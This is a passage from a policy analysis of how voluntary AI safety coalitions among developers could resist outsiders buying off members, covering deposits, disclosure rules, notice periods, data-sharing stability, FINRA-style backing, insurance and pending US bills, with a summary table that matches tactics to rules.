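A rule that members must disclose any separate deal would expose hidden arrangements, such as cheap chips in return for a quicker release, and let the other members respond before they had lost much. But publicity can also help the outsider, since in theory divide-and-conquer offers work best when everyone can see them. In laboratory experiments, secrecy either reduced exclusion or made little difference. A sensible compromise might be for members to disclose offers confidentially to the coalition's office before accepting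 them, so that the office could warn members without announcing each of the outsider's successes.

**Equal terms.** If an outsider must offer every member the same amount, breaking the four-member coalition costs 40 instead of 20. The coalition has no power over the outsider, so its members would have to agree to refuse unequal offers. In the laboratory, equal terms reduced exclusion only when buyers could also talk to each other. The main drawback is that members have different needs. A small developer may need a discount that Google doesn't, and would lose a useful contract if unequal deals were banned.

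**Notice before leaving.** In the earlier example of a repeated safety rule, complying forever was worth 20 to a firm and dropping out was worth 15, so an outsider could get a firm to leave by paying it a little over 5. Suppose instead that a firm must give a year's notice and comply until it leaves, and that the other firms stop complying when it does. Leaving is then worth only 8, the normal benefit of one more year, so the outsider must pay just over 12.

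A notice requirement works only if somebody checks that the firm keeps complying. It also delays a determined member's exit but doesn't prevent it. The first American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect in November 2020, more than three years after its announcement, and the next president reversed it within months. The second took effect in January 2026. A safety coalition might still value a delay of even a year, since AI develops quickly.

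**Deposits.** Each member could pay a deposit that it forfeits by leaving. With a deposit of 6 in the four-member example, the last member approached would lose 16 by leaving, but the outside firm would gain only 15 from a collapse, so it wouldn't buy that member out. The member before it could therefore also save the coalition by refusing, and so could each earlier member. A deposit of 6 thus protects this coalition even against offers made in turn, which would otherwise break it for almost nothing.

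The deposit has to be large compared with what the outsider stands to gain. The Frontier Model Forum's three-year funding commitment is perhaps $1.5 million a member, and a modest discount on chips could be worth many times that. A large enough deposit might be hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would hesitate to hand over that much under rules their competitors helped write, so fewer might join.

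**Club benefits, which only members get, make a coalition harder to split.** In the six-firm example, a club benefit worth 8 left each member only 1 better off than a free rider, and raising it to 12 would widen the margin to 5. The benefit is most reliable when it comes from outside the group, as with the European code of practice, because benefits that depend on other members shrink with each exit. Withholding a benefit from outsiders is bad for safety if the benefit is a warning about an attack.

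### Can competitors share data without breaking up?

Members of a sharing coalition may leave to form a smaller one, even if no outsider offers them anything. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. In its model, firms swap parts of their datasets, which makes each firm's predictions more accurate, and then compete for the same customers. An exchange is stable if no group of firms could increase every member's market share by leaving and swapping data only with each other. The group must assume the worst case, that the firms it leaves behind will share everything.

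If all customers choose the most accurate firm, a stable exchange always exists, but it may leave out a firm. If three equal firms all share, each gets a third of the market, but two of them could exclude the other and get half each.

In most markets a slightly worse product still sells, so suppose each firm's market share is proportional to the data it receives from others. If six firms exchange all their data, each has 16.7% of the market. If four leave and exchange data only with each other, each of the four receives data from three firms and gets 21.4%, while the two left behind get 7.1% each. Whatever exchange the six choose, some group could break away and raise every member's share by nearly 29%.

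Breakaways also come from unequal bargains. In the three-firm case, the excluded firm can offer all its data to one of the other two and ask for very little in return. The firm that accepts becomes the clear leader, and the excluded firm gets a small share instead of nothing. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange exists again if any group that forms must split its market revenue equally. The firm that accepted the unequal bargain would then have to give up half the pair's revenue and would be no better off than before.

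The equal-split rule guarantees that a stable arrangement exists, but that arrangement may leave some firms out. In the three-firm case, two firms share without the third. The rule also binds groups that have broken away, and the model doesn't explain who would enforce it on them. Firms in the model care only about their share of the market, and sharing data costs them nothing. Tang and colleagues ran simulations using Californian house prices, but these tested how quickly a computer could find a stable exchange, not whether real firms would keep to one. Competing AI developers that pooled their revenue would also have an obvious antitrust problem.

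The model does support a more modest rule, the Frontier Model Forum's ban on using shared threat reports to improve commercial products. If members obey it, sharing reports doesn't change who wins customers, and members lose their main reason to form an exclusive breakaway group.

### Rules that bind everyone

All the rules so far bind only firms that stay in the coalition, whereas a law also binds firms outside it. In the six-firm example, a firm gains 7 by dropping the safety rule, so a fine of more than 7 on any firm that drops it removes the gain. An outsider that wants a firm to break the rule has to cover the fine as well.

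Dario Amodei made much the same case when he proposed legislation on 30 November. He welcomed the White House Accord but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's Greek report on the proposal, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff had argued in September that only legislation could require every company to have independent monitors (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

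A self-regulatory body can have the same force if the state backs it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's plan, is a private body, but American law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only one, so a broker that leaves it must also leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA also reserves board seats for small firms, which limits how much a few large firms can control by voting.

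Companies have begun to challenge this arrangement in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government had reviewed the decision, because FINRA is a private body using public power. An AI version would face the same challenge. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was considering an AI watchdog modeled on FINRA that month. If companies had no legal duty to belong, the watchdog would be much more like the Frontier Model Forum than FINRA.

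The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident, has no such law. It inspects plants, grades them and presents the results to the heads of the other operators. Its grades matter because the government's nuclear regulator can close a plant and the operators' own mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO. An operator that resigned from INPO would have to find insurance elsewhere and explain itself to the regulator.

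Insurance might do a similar job for AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurance reduces harm even though insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers can set premiums by risk, monitor customers and refuse cover to those that ignore safety practices. But they have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers and accepted superficial compliance.

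Trout argues that insurance could do most for AI if one specialised insurer covered a few major developers against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Having a single insurer would prevent developers from shopping around for the easiest terms. Trout also wants to bar developers from insuring themselves through a company they fully own. He thinks a single specialised insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover.

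Nobody has tried this for frontier AI, and insurance against a catastrophe with no precedent is very hard to price. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. A mutual would also be a coalition itself. Each developer's premiums would help pay for the others' disasters, so members would have strong reasons to watch each other.

### What Congress is considering

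Several American states already bind developers. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, in *United States*). No federal law does this yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower one:

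| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What the government could do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Accept review by independent verifiers | Block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Refuse approval | Independent bodies, not the government, do the testing |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Admit government evaluators and meet government standards | Block a release or limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |
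| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down and report incidents | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Covers only systems that developers offer to others |

The SAFE AI Act bears most directly on a coalition that wants to slow down, because a government limit on the growth of capabilities would bind a firm that refused to join. The act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, announced the outline on 19 November. Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

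The original FRONTIER Act had more force than a voluntary code. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that companies that defied the order could face civil or criminal penalties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that developers would also have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks and report incidents.

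The Kill Switch bill sets the clearest penalty, a fine of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order, or about $7.3 billion a year. A fine that large could outweigh the gains from a separate deal. But the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if the developer sells access, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face hack that prompted it.

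Any threshold exempts some firms. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Smaller firms may pose little danger now, but a dominant supplier could back one just below the threshold. A national law also can't easily bind a foreign developer that doesn't sell in the country.

Only one proposal targets separate deals directly. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters would ban shared board members, cross-ownership and exclusive bundles, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. This would remove much of a cloud supplier's power over a safety coalition, but it would also break up several of the coalition's likely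 members. The framework isn't yet a bill and doesn't define an AI company.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts they will be hard to pass even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, because Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. Some critics find the proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI that people can't control.

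Outside backing also has drawbacks. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, says that testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. In a paper she co-wrote, she warns that the industry could capture its regulators and that rules could protect the leading firms from competition (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). When a law backs the rules, a dominant firm no longer has to win over several members of a coalition if it can persuade one president or a few legislators, as Meta and Nvidia seem to have done in the summer of 2026.

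### Matching rules to tactics

In the table, "argument alone" covers formal models as well as informal reasoning.

| Tactic or weakness | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding on a costly safety rule | High quorum | Argument alone |
| Free riding on a costly safety rule | Law or compulsory membership | Evidence: brokers can't leave FINRA and keep trading |
| Buying members of an information-sharing group | Low quorum | Evidence: in the laboratory, exclusion fell when the seller needed more signatures |
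| Approaching members one at a time | Deposits and notice before leaving | Argument alone, though experiments show that the tactic works |
| Offering some members better terms | Equal terms, with members free to talk | Evidence: laboratory experiments |
| Hidden separate deals | Disclosure | Mixed: publicity can also help the outsider |
| Filling a committee with allies | One vote per corporate group, limits on dominance and supermajorities | Some evidence: the 802.20 group and the ISO ballot |
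| Stalling under a unanimity rule | Supermajority and a neutral casting vote | Argument alone |
| Hiring a coalition's staff | Cooling-off periods | Argument alone |
| Buying a shared supplier | Neutral ownership of tools and open licences | Some evidence: customers left Scale but kept access to Promptfoo's code |
| Breaking up a data exchange with a lopsided bargain | Equal split of revenue | Argument alone, and the stable exchange may still leave firms out |
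| Shopping for the easiest insurer | One compulsory mutual insurer | Argument alone for AI |
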